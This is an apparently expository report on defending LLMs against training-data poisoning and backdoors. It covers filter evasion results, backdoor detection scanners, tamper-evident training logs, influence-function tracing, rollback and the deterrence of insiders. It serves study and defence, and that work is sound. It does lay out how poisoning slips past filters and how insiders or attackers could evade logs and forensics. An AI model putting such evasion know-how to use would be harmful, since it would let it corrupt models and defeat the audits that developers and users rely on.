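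These are the shares of questions to which GPT-4.1 answered with the target's name after three of the defences:

| Target | Random 10% removed | Fully informed AI reviewer | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points may be chance. Paraphrasing seems to have weakened the attack, especially for Stalin, but did not reliably stop it. The team also trained a classifier on poisoned examples for these four targets, which a real developer wouldn't have. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three.

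The attack worked best under conditions an outsider would find hard to arrange. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poison, not the number of poisoned examples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for their backdoor. A few hundred web comments would therefore probably achieve nothing in a pretraining set. A contractor who supplies most of a fine-tuning dataset is a more plausible attacker. The attack also worked better with more open-ended questions. With 5,000 of the most open-ended ones, Gemma-3 named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 moderately open-ended ones. Across three sizes of Gemma-3, the attack worked for more of the 30 public figures tested when the model was larger.

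Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on data filters to stop sophisticated poisoning. They recommend also auditing the trained model and examining its internal workings. The poisoned examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

### Testing the trained model

The simplest audit is to ask the model questions that weren't in its training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, an AI judge flagged every direct-questioning test of models that consistently favoured Reagan, but it also flagged 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well against a later version of the attack, in which models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan.

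Most backdoors are hard to detect by testing the model, because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. Egler and colleagues tested an AI reviewer that couldn't see the training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 19.4% of harmful fine-tuning jobs when it could only run a standard set of harmful requests, and 1.4% when it could only make up its own questions. Reading the data helps partly because it can reveal the trigger, which the reviewer can then try on the model. Keeping the exact training data therefore allows a developer to run a better behavioural test.

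Someone who has the weights but not the data can search for the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried many candidate tokens on backdoored models and recovered single-token triggers. Some tokens that looked like triggers were general ways of getting the model to misbehave. When a backdoor responded to a concept instead of a fixed phrase, related words often set it off too. A model trained to react to certain US politicians also reacted to others, which gives a tester more chances to find the backdoor by accident.

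Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat parts of its training data. It then checks whether any phrases from the output draw unusual attention inside the model or make its answers unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 20%.

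Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the response varies. The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) generated 512 pieces of text from a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with it.

If the original model is available, an auditor can look at what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) converts the differences between two models into ranked lists of words. The aim is for words related to the backdoor to appear near the top. The best method compared the weights and put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, but an auditor wouldn't know which of the ten words mattered. The paper also describes ways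 to hide a backdoor from each type of comparison, and no single method withstood all of these attacks. These methods require the right original model, which an auditor can verify if the training log contains its hash.

### Three attacks on the same dataset

Suppose a developer's filters approve a fine-tuning dataset on Monday and training starts on Friday. These are three ways in which poison could still be in it:

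| What happened | What the filters do | What a tamper-evident log does |
|---|---|---|
| On Wednesday, someone swaps 250 approved documents for poisoned ones | Nothing, unless the developer runs them again | Shows that the data no longer matches Monday's hashes |
| The supplier delivered the poison with the rest of the data | May catch it if it looks unusual | Records it faithfully, and every check passes |
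| On Monday, an insider turned the filters off | Nothing, because they never ran | Shows it, if someone logged the filtering too |

Running the filters again on Friday would help with the swap only if they could recognise the poison. The log lets the developer detect the swap even if the new documents look harmless. If the poison was already in the data the supplier committed, the developer can catch it only with the filters or by testing the model.

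The insider gets past both defences if the log covers only the dataset. The developer would hash the unfiltered documents, and the hashes would match on Friday. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two versions of this attack. The insider can replace a good filter with a bad one, or interfere with the filter's development so that it never works properly. They recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a filter and keeping a tamper-proof log of the changes.

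### Logging what a filter did

A list of approved changes doesn't prove that the approved filter ran on a particular dataset. For that, the developer could log the following each time:

- hashes of the filter's code, settings and any model it uses
- the Merkle root of the documents that went in, and of those that came out
- the hash of each rejected document, with its score and the rule it broke
- who started the job and who approved this version of the filter

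Recording a hash and a score for all 100 million documents would take 4 GB, at about 40 bytes per document. FineWeb2 already keeps a simple record of this kind. It saves one document from each cluster of near-copies and records how many were in the cluster. If a page appeared 250 times, the count would still show this after the copies were removed.

These records would expose a filter that someone had switched off. If the filter normally rejects one document in a thousand, a night in which it processed two million and rejected none would look wrong. A more careful insider might exempt a single website and let through 250 documents, which would barely change the total. To catch this, an auditor can run the approved version of the filter on the same input and compare the output. The auditor can do this only if the developer has also kept the rejected documents.

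Some filters are harder to repeat than others. Deduplication has to be rerun on the whole dataset because whether it removes a document depends on the other documents. An AI reviewer's outputs may differ on a second run, so the developer should save the originals, and the auditor should expect a few differences. If the differences all involve one supplier, the auditor should investigate.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest canary tests, in which the developer gives the filter malicious documents it should catch. If the filter usually catches 90 of 100 and one day catches 50, someone may have tampered with it. A canary test would miss the exempted website unless some of the test documents appeared to come from that site. The developer also has to remove any test documents that get through, or they will end up in the training data.

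Attackers could use a detailed log of rejections to learn what the filter misses. The developer can publish only the log's Merkle root and show the entries to an auditor in confidence.

None of this helps if an insider weakened the filter before anyone approved it, for example by mislabelling its training examples, because rerunning the filter would give the same result. But once somebody discovers the weakness, the developer can use the log to find every dataset the filter passed and recheck them with a better filter.

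## Tracing a backdoor back to its source

Suppose a customer reports that a coding assistant sometimes adds a command that downloads a program from an unknown website. The developer's filters and tests missed the problem, so the developer has to reproduce the behaviour, find the training examples that caused it, look up who supplied them and when the model trained on them, and repair every affected model. A tamper-evident log helps with most of this, but it can't show which of several million examples caused the behaviour.

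### Reproducing the behaviour

The developer needs the customer's prompt, the settings and the exact model. If the log contains a hash of every released model, the developer can confirm that it is testing the right one. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so one harmless answer proves little. If the command appears in 10% of answers, the developer has a 12% chance of missing it in 20 attempts and needs 44 attempts for a 99% chance of seeing it. Once it appears, the developer can delete parts of the prompt until the command stops appearing. If the command appears only when the prompt contains a particular file path, that path is probably the trigger.

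Sometimes the developer knows what the model did but not what triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out semantic triggers, such as the year being 2028, from the bad behaviour alone. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to get the model to repeat what it learned, as Microsoft's scanner does. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, found that the output often includes whole poisoned examples, which give the developer text to search for. According to AI News, the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code.

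Some poison has no trigger phrase and affects a whole type of task, for example by making every short poem mention a certain animal. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks. It picks the three tasks on which the two models' next-word probabilities differ most. On those tasks, it looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's, and it reports the model as poisoned if one appears in at least 60% of the answers.

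The tests of this method covered 216 poisoned models. Each model in the main set was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method worked best when the attack was strong, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. It can't find poison in a task that isn't on the list.

### Searching the text

If the developer has a file path or a repeated phrase, they can search the training data for it. An exact search finds every document that contains it. BM25, a standard text search method, also finds partial matches. It ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving more weight to rare words.

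Before searching, the developer should check the stored files against the log. An insider who planted the poison might have deleted it after training, and the search would then find nothing. The log would still list the missing documents' hashes and perhaps their supplier, so the developer would know where to look.

Text search fails when the poison shares no words with the behaviour it causes. For example, searching for German would not have found Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers.

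### Estimating each example's influence

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if the model had never trained on a particular example. The direct test would be to retrain the model without that example, which nobody can afford to do for millions of them. The estimate uses gradients instead:

influence of example z on answer q = g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_q and g_z are the gradients for the answer and the example, and H describes how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so researchers have to approximate it for an LLM. The simplest methods leave it out and multiply the gradients directly. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for the harmful answer is (2, 1). An example with the gradient (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so training on it makes the harmful answer more likely. One with the gradient (−1,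 1) scores −1 and has the opposite effect.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this fast enough for large datasets by using only the model's last four blocks and compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, the roughly 155 million documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set would take about a week, or more if the documents were longer than the fine-tuning examples.

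They tested the method on two models that had trained on insecure code and then started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. For each model, they compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 similar but secure ones. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. Even with the Mistral result, investigators would have a lot to read. If 250 poisoned examples were hidden among the 939,343 and scored that well against the rest, an average of about 127,000 clean examples would rank above each poisoned one.

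*f-INE* (2025) reports somewhat similar results for deliberate poison. It used a set of instructions that someone had poisoned to make a model more negative about Joe Biden. More than 60% of the poisoned instructions were in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method. A random ranking would have put 20% there.

The examples that influence functions rank highest are not always the ones that taught the model the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. This let them check which behaviour depended on those sentences and whether influence functions ranked them highly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the right pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt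 himself", the best figure was 30%, and for facts it was 35%. Many of the other examples were related, such as a sentence that mentioned Paris but not France. BM25 found the "himself" pattern every time, but did worse than the best influence function on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns.

These figures come from comparing each example's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. For two of the patterns, the correct sentence alone was not enough. An investigator could make a similar comparison for a backdoor by running the same prompt with and without the trigger.

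Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame". Influence functions also always rank some training example first, even if the real cause was a change to the training code.

### Poison forensics

A single poisoned document may have too little influence to measure, which is why Baracaldo and colleagues tested whole sources. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, searched for groups of poisoned examples without needing to know their sources. They started with an input that the poisoned model got wrong, such as a photo with a yellow square added as a trigger. The search works like this:

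1. For each training example, calculate roughly how the model's weights would change if it forgot that example.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping what it learned from everything else.
4. Give the copy the photo with the yellow square. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, treat the cluster as innocent and drop it from the search.
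5. Divide the remaining examples and repeat until there are no more innocent clusters to drop.

In one experiment, the poisoned model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster of training data raised this to about 98%, because poison made up a larger share of the remaining data. Unlearning a poisoned cluster lowered it to about 0.1%.

In nine combinations of attacks and datasets, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The searches took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on one GPU. The team also tried an influence function, which scored less than 69% on both measures for a small image dataset and had not finished after 15 days on a larger one.

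Attackers could hide from the search only by weakening their attack. When they made poisoned photos affect the model more like clean ones, the share of identified examples that were really poisoned fell from 99.5% to 95.9%, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%.

Shan and colleagues tested only classifiers for images and malware. Poison made up 10% of the training data in their main image-backdoor tests, whereas 250 documents among 155 million is one in 620,000. So few documents might not form a separate cluster. Step 3 also requires training on all the other data, which for an LLM could take as much compute as the original pretraining.

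| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poison forensics (Shan and colleagues, 2022) | Image and malware classifiers | Found at least 96.8% of the poison |
| *f-INE* (2025) | Poisoned instructions | Ranked over 60% of the poison in the top 20% |
| Compressed gradients (Reddy and colleagues, 2026) | LLMs fine-tuned on insecure code | Ranked the insecure example higher in 60.4% or 86.5% of pairs |
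| Influence functions (Sindlinger and colleagues, 2026) | Small language models trained from scratch | At best, 30% to 86% of the top ten were correct |

None of the language-model tests in this table planted a backdoor during pretraining and then traced it.

### Looking up the suspects in the log

Suppose a search for the file path finds 212 documents, and the developer sees in the log that 205 of them arrived on 3 March in a delivery from Contractor B. That contractor supplied only 2% of the data, so if the path were spread evenly, about four of the documents would have come from it. The developer can now check everything else Contractor B delivered. Shan and colleagues expected provenance records to help identify an unreliable supplier or a hacked server in this way.

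Contractor B may still be innocent. It might have supplied the manuals for a program that uses this file path, which would explain why all 205 documents mention it. To find out, the developer can load a checkpoint from before the delivery and train two copies of the model, one with the 205 documents and one without. The log provides the order of the other documents and the settings, so the developer can keep both the same. If only the first copy learns to add the command, the documents are the cause. If neither does, the developer should look for another cause.

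*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) proposes also recording each example's influence in the log. Its system, FG-Trac, records when each example entered the pipeline, whether the developer used it for training or testing, and when the training program processed it. The system also multiplies gradients at chosen checkpoints to estimate how training examples affect the model's answers on selected target examples. It hashes these records into a Merkle tree and puts the root on a blockchain.

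The team first tried this on 60,000 small photos. One photo of a deer had influence scores of about +9 to +12 on other deer and about −1.6 on animals such as frogs, which is what one would expect. They also tested it with a more complex model on two sets of brain scans:

| Dataset | Time per pass without FG-Trac | Time per pass with FG-Trac | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 photos | 9.31 seconds | 9.47 seconds | 1.2 GB |
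| Scans of 871 people | 0.53 seconds | 1.31 seconds | 1.1 GB |
| Scans of 582 people | 0.28 seconds | 0.83 seconds | 0.48 GB |

The log of the photos covers 100 passes, so it uses about 200 bytes per photo per pass. At that rate, the log for a single pass over 155 million documents would be about 31 GB.

Chen and colleagues did not test FG-Trac on an LLM or on poisoned data. For an LLM, the influence scores would be the part that needs the most compute. Calculating an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it, so scoring every example at ten checkpoints would take roughly as much as ten more passes through the data. The developer would also have to choose the target examples before it knew the trigger. It could use less compute by logging which examples the program used, saving the checkpoints, and calculating the scores only after someone finds a backdoor.

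FG-Trac also assumes that nobody bypasses the logging software, so an insider who did could leave the poisoned examples out of the record.

### Tracing participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Hospitals might do this with patient records. Each client trains on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes to a server, which combines them. The server never receives the data, so it can't search for a trigger, but it can identify which client sent each update.

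Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, use this to find attackers after someone notices a wrong answer. Their system, FLForensics, saves the shared model and every client's update at regular intervals. It then gives each client a score:

score = −Σ α × (g · u)

In each saved round, g is the gradient for the wrong answer, u is the client's update, and α is the learning rate. A positive total means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

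An honest client can also get a high score. If the model mistakes a truck for a bird, a client with many real photos of birds may have pushed it towards answering "bird". FLForensics therefore calculates a second score using a random image labelled "bird". The honest client scores highly on both, while an attacker scores highly mainly on the first.

The team tested three attacks on four image datasets and one set of tweets, with 20% of the clients malicious. The system classified 95% to 100% of the clients correctly. In one of the weaker results, it missed a tenth of the malicious clients, but retraining without the ones it caught still cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

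A log of hashes alone would not be enough, because the calculation requires the updates themselves. Storing them took 3 to 22 GB for these small models. For an LLM with 7 billion parameters, full updates from 100 clients would take about 1.4 TB per round at two bytes per parameter, though LoRA updates would be much smaller. The clients should also sign their updates, because FLForensics assumes that the server is honest, and without signatures a dishonest server could invent an update and blame a client for it.

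Even when the tracing works, it identifies only accounts, not the people behind them. One attacker may control many accounts, and can open new ones when the server bans the old ones. FLForensics still classified 98% of clients correctly when 40% were malicious. But an attacker could also use a new account in every round. By default, the system saves updates only every tenth round, so an account that took part in just one round would have a one in ten chance of being in the record.

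The server could save every round using ten times the storage, but it would still have only one update from each account. FLForensics works partly by adding up a client's influence over many rounds. It was not tested against attackers who keep changing accounts. In a related test, each malicious client attacked in a random 20% of rounds, and FLForensics missed 35% of those clients, although the backdoor worked only 20% of the time. To stop someone from returning under new names, the server would have to check who is behind each account before letting it join.

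### Finding every affected model

Once the developer knows which documents are poisoned, it can use the log to list every training run that included them. It also has to check any model that started from an affected model or trained on its answers. If the developer has published any of these models, it can release their hashes so that outsiders can check whether they have a copy.

OpenAI traced a harmless quirk in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. An optional "Nerdy" personality wrote only 2.5% of the answers but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions. This imbalance helped OpenAI trace the problem to a reward signal that favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. A feedback loop in training had then spread the habit beyond that personality.

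OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained words for goblins and similar creatures. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Investigators could have used a log of training runs to find which models had used the faulty reward signal, but only after identifying that signal as the cause.

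### Rolling back and retraining

Li and colleagues leave automatic recovery from poisoning to future work, but a developer can use a log like theirs to roll back by hand. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant added Contractor B's delivery partway through training, and the log shows that the model first saw a poisoned document at step 40,250. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the last clean one is from step 40,200. The developer removes the poisoned documents from the dataset, loads that checkpoint and resumes training, repeating 49 clean steps as well as every step from 40,250 onward.

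If the run had 80,957 steps, like Open-1B's, the developer would have to redo 40,757 of them, or about half. At Open-1B's speed, that would take 15 days, compared with 29.5 days for retraining from scratch.

Rolling back saves much less time when the poison is spread throughout the run. If the training software shuffled 250 poisoned web comments into the same run at random, the first would appear, on average, at about this step:

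(80,957 + 1) / (250 + 1) ≈ 323

The developer would then have to repeat more than 99% of the run.

The developer also has to find the earliest poisoned document. If its search missed one that the model saw at step 12,000, the checkpoint from step 40,200 isn't clean. A few missed documents may do no harm, since 100 were too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the developer should test the trigger on the old checkpoint before resuming training, and again on the finished model.

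Removing too much data is usually safer than removing too little. Deleting some harmless documents does the developer little damage, whereas wrongly accusing a supplier could ruin its business. When Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a fine-tuning dataset that their method linked most strongly to unsafe answers, the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training fell by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their other abilities.

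Removing the obvious sources doesn't always remove what the model learned from them. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost only 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the original had learned. A false claim about a car maker might also survive if other documents hint at it. A backdoor with a rare trigger is less likely to survive, because few other documents would contain the trigger.

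A developer who can't afford to retrain can try to weaken the backdoor with more training. Lin et al. (2026) added known triggers to backdoored models, then fine-tuned the models to give harmless answers. This reduced the attacks' average success rate to 4.41%. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence functions to find suspicious examples in a text summariser's training data, then trains the model in the opposite direction on those it flags as poisoned.

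These methods repair one model but leave the poison in the dataset, so the developer still has to remove it before training the next model. The developer should keep the old log entries and store a copy of the poisoned documents where no training program can load them. Without that copy, it will have only hashes as evidence if Contractor B disputes the finding.

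## Whether logs deter attackers

If Contractor B expects the developer to trace a backdoor to its delivery, it may decide not to plant one. A log could deter some attacks it cannot block. Whether it does depends on how likely attackers think they are to be caught and what they would lose.

### How large the penalty has to be

*ReplayAudit* includes a simple model of the decision. A dishonest training provider gains G if nobody detects the cheating and loses F if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, the provider can expect to make, on average:

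(1 − p)G − pF

Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which means:

F > G(1 − p)/p

Some attackers keep their gain even when caught. By the time someone finds a backdoor, for example, the attacker may already have used it to steal data. The penalty then has to exceed G/p. For an audit that picks 10 steps at random from a 200-step run, the two formulas give:

| Bad steps | Chance of detection | Penalty needed if a caught attacker gains nothing | Penalty needed if the attacker keeps the gain |
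|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 times the gain | 20 times |
| 5 | 22.8% | 3.38 times | 4.38 times |
| 10 | 40.9% | 1.45 times | 2.45 times |

A provider that only wants to save money is fairly easy to deter. If the computing for a 200-step job costs $10,000, skipping one step saves $50, and any penalty above $950 makes that unprofitable on average. Skipping ten steps saves $500 but is easier to detect, so a penalty of about $725 is enough. A client could secure either penalty by holding back $1,000 of the fee until after the audit.

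Poisoners can gain far more from a few steps. Suppose a rival of the client offers the provider $100,000 to plant a backdoor, which takes three poisoned steps. The audit has a 14.3% chance of picking at least one of them, so the penalty would have to exceed about $598,000 to deter the provider. If the client could only impose a penalty of $100,000, it would need a better than even chance of detection and would have to pick 42 of the 200 steps instead of 10.

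*ReplayAudit* assumes that the attacker cheats once, cares only about the average result regardless of risk, and can be penalized. It leaves out repeated dealings, where a provider that hopes for years of work from the same client could lose that work as well as incur the penalty. An employee who has already decided to quit may have less to lose than the penalty assumed in the model. The paper's experiments did not measure deterrence.

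### Covert security

Cryptographers used to design most protocols to withstand either participants who follow the rules but try to learn secrets, or participants who will break the rules in any way they can. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) added a third type, participants who cheat only if they expect not to be caught. Each of its protocols has a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that honest participants will detect an attempt to cheat.

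A replay audit saves work by checking only some steps. Similarly, one person might prepare two scrambled copies of a program, and a second person might open one at random to check it, then use the unopened one. If one copy is bad, the checker has a 50% chance of opening it. This takes much less work than proving that every copy is good.

Because the deterrence factor is a minimum, the client has to plan for the kind of cheating that is hardest to detect. If the audit checks ten of 200 steps, that means a single bad step, which the audit has a 5% chance of detecting. If the poison was already in the dataset when the client hashed it, the chance is zero, and no penalty for failing the audit would deter whoever put it there.

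To deter attackers, detection also has to lead to punishment, but a cheat who is caught can deny it. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) presents protocols that give the honest party proof of cheating that outsiders can check. Signatures can provide such proof for training logs. If the provider signed its sealed records, the client could show a court both the signed result of step 120 and a replay that contradicts it.

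### Which attackers have something to lose

When poison is in the data from the start, the attacker gets caught only if someone discovers the backdoor and the developer then traces it to the right person:

p = chance of discovery × chance of identifying the attacker

If these are 10% and 20%, p is 2%, and the penalty has to exceed 49 times the gain. If better records raise the second figure to 80%, p rises to 8% and the required penalty falls to 11.5 times the gain. Even perfect records couldn't bring it below nine times the gain, because nine out of ten backdoors would remain undiscovered. To lower it further, the developer would need better filters and tests.

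The penalty also varies a great deal between attackers:

| Attacker | What the records may reveal | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The account that changed the data or code | Dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Contractor or training provider | A signed delivery or training record | Lost fees and contracts, or damages |
| Buyer of an expired domain | The web address and the date of the change | Little, unless the company that sold the domain identifies the buyer |
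| Anonymous commenter | The page and the time of the crawl | Usually none |
| Activist who poisons openly | What the activist has already announced | Little, and the publicity may be welcome |

As with the anonymous commenter, the log does not identify an intruder who uses an employee's stolen password, but here it also attributes the intruder's actions to an innocent person.

Attackers may also respond to a log by switching to another method. An employee who knows that the company hashes every file could post poisoned comments on the web instead. The developer would still be better off, because Graf and colleagues estimate that the employee would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages to have the same effect as editing 250 files.

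### The ByteDance case

In August 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu. In an internal notice that November, described in 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the company accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company said that its official projects were unaffected, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). It had also called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

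In a podcast interview summarised in 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), Tian admitted that he stopped or stalled another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He said he did so because the intern had been shutting down other people's jobs, and he denies "poisoning" anything. Former colleagues allege that he disrupted two projects over four months, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

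The first court to rule found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Tian admits some interference, but the longer campaign of sabotage remains an allegation. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a report by Tian's accusers, also alleges that he used checkpoints to create login backdoors. These are hidden ways into a computer system, not behaviours trained into a model. The case is still relevant to poisoning because it involves an insider with access to the training machines.

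The colleagues' account is one-sided but unusually detailed about the role of records. From May to July 2024, engineers struggled to tell whether the failures came from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. On 30 July, one of them found altered code on a training machine by chance. According to *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, the changes were inside containers, the packaged copies of software that the machines ran. The team's version-control system did not track those copies.

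The engineers then checked who had logged in to the machine. 凤凰网科技 reports that the records listed only the machine's owner and Tian. The next day, colleagues found what they describe as sabotage code in his personal folder. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reports that they later found a suspicious change in the code history and blamed it for problems in an earlier project.

The login records helped identify a suspect, but only after someone had found the altered code by chance. The records were also consistent with an innocent explanation. When a manager asked Tian why he had logged in, he reportedly said he had been studying the code. Recording the container's hash before and after his session would have shown whether the code had changed.

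If the colleagues are right, the team could have found the altered code much sooner by comparing the container's hash with an approved one before each job. That check would not have caught what Tian admits to, because a program can be stopped without changing any file. To catch that, the team would have needed a log of who stopped each job.

The colleagues also say that Tian attended the meetings where engineers discussed what to investigate next. An insider who attends such meetings can prepare for any check planned in advance. Choosing the checks at random after the records are sealed removes that advantage.

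If the colleagues' account is accurate, the login records did not deter Tian. He may not have known about them, or may have assumed nobody would check them. The penalty might not deter others either. If the chance of detection is 5%, a penalty of 500,000 yuan outweighs a gain of up to about 26,000 yuan. If the chance is 22.8%, it outweighs a gain of up to about 148,000 yuan. ByteDance also reported Tian to his university and to two industry anti-fraud alliances. But by October 2026 his start-up had raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, so the case hasn't kept him out of the industry.

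One case can't show how often logs deter people. There is no record of those who considered sabotage and decided against it, or of those who carried it out and were never caught.

### Symantec's certificates

More evidence comes from the public logs of website certificates, which outsiders can search for certificates that nobody should have issued. In September 2015, Google found an entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested, issued by Symantec's subsidiary Thawte. Symantec said employees had created it for testing, and fired them.

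Symantec first reported 23 test certificates. Google found several more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016 for Chrome to keep trusting them.

In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found more improper certificates, some of which Symantec had issued after the new rule took effect. Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert later that year, and Chrome finished removing the old certificates in 2018.

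The logs made it hard for Symantec to understate what it had done, and gave Google grounds for a penalty that drove Symantec out of the market. Other issuers could see that they might lose their business too, which may well have made them more careful. But the case doesn't prove that, and Symantec itself kept making mistakes while it knew people were watching.

A log of LLM training would probably deter attackers less than public logs of website certificates do. Google could recognise a false google.com certificate immediately, whereas nobody can recognise a poisoned document from its hash. Google also controlled a browser that could reject false certificates. The nearest equivalent for LLMs might be a group of large customers that refused to buy any model without an audited log.

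### Testing deterrence directly

Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether people behave differently when an audit trail is available. Such an experiment would be hard to run for sabotage because sabotage is rare. If one employee in 1,000 sabotaged a project each year, and a log prevented half these attempts, a year-long study with 5,000 people in each group would find, on average, five cases in the group without the log and 2.5 in the group with it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

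Carelessness would be easier to study. A developer could tell a randomly chosen half of its contractors that it signs and logs every delivery and will trace errors back to them. It could then count copied answers and wrong labels in both groups. This would show whether the log made people more careful, though a contractor paid to plant a backdoor might respond differently.

### What the EU AI Act requires

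The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, whether or not the logs deter attackers. The three relevant articles apply to high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants.

Article 10 requires companies to manage training data properly, including where it comes from and how they label and clean it. They must also make sure it is as free of errors as possible.

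Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Ojewale and colleagues explain that the aim is to let regulators check whether a system operated as intended. The uses it lists for these logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring a system after its release, also concern operation. A company could therefore comply without logging any training steps. The Act requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, but a backdoor could go undetected for longer.

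Article 15 names data poisoning and requires companies, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. It doesn't require hashes or tamper-evident logs, though a company could use them as part of its defence.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

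The company pays the fines for breaking these rules, not the person who poisoned its data. The Act could still affect attackers indirectly, if companies that fear a fine keep better records and catch more attackers.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A log that can identify a saboteur also records what everyone else does, including when they work and what mistakes they make. Ojewale and colleagues warn that companies should not use audit logs to justify surveillance of workers or users. They recommend recording as little personal information as possible, limiting who can read the log, and recording who reads it. A company could also identify staff by number in the log and have someone outside the team keep the list of names, revealing a name only during an investigation. The login records in the ByteDance case were fairly basic, so a company may not need to record every keystroke to find a suspect.

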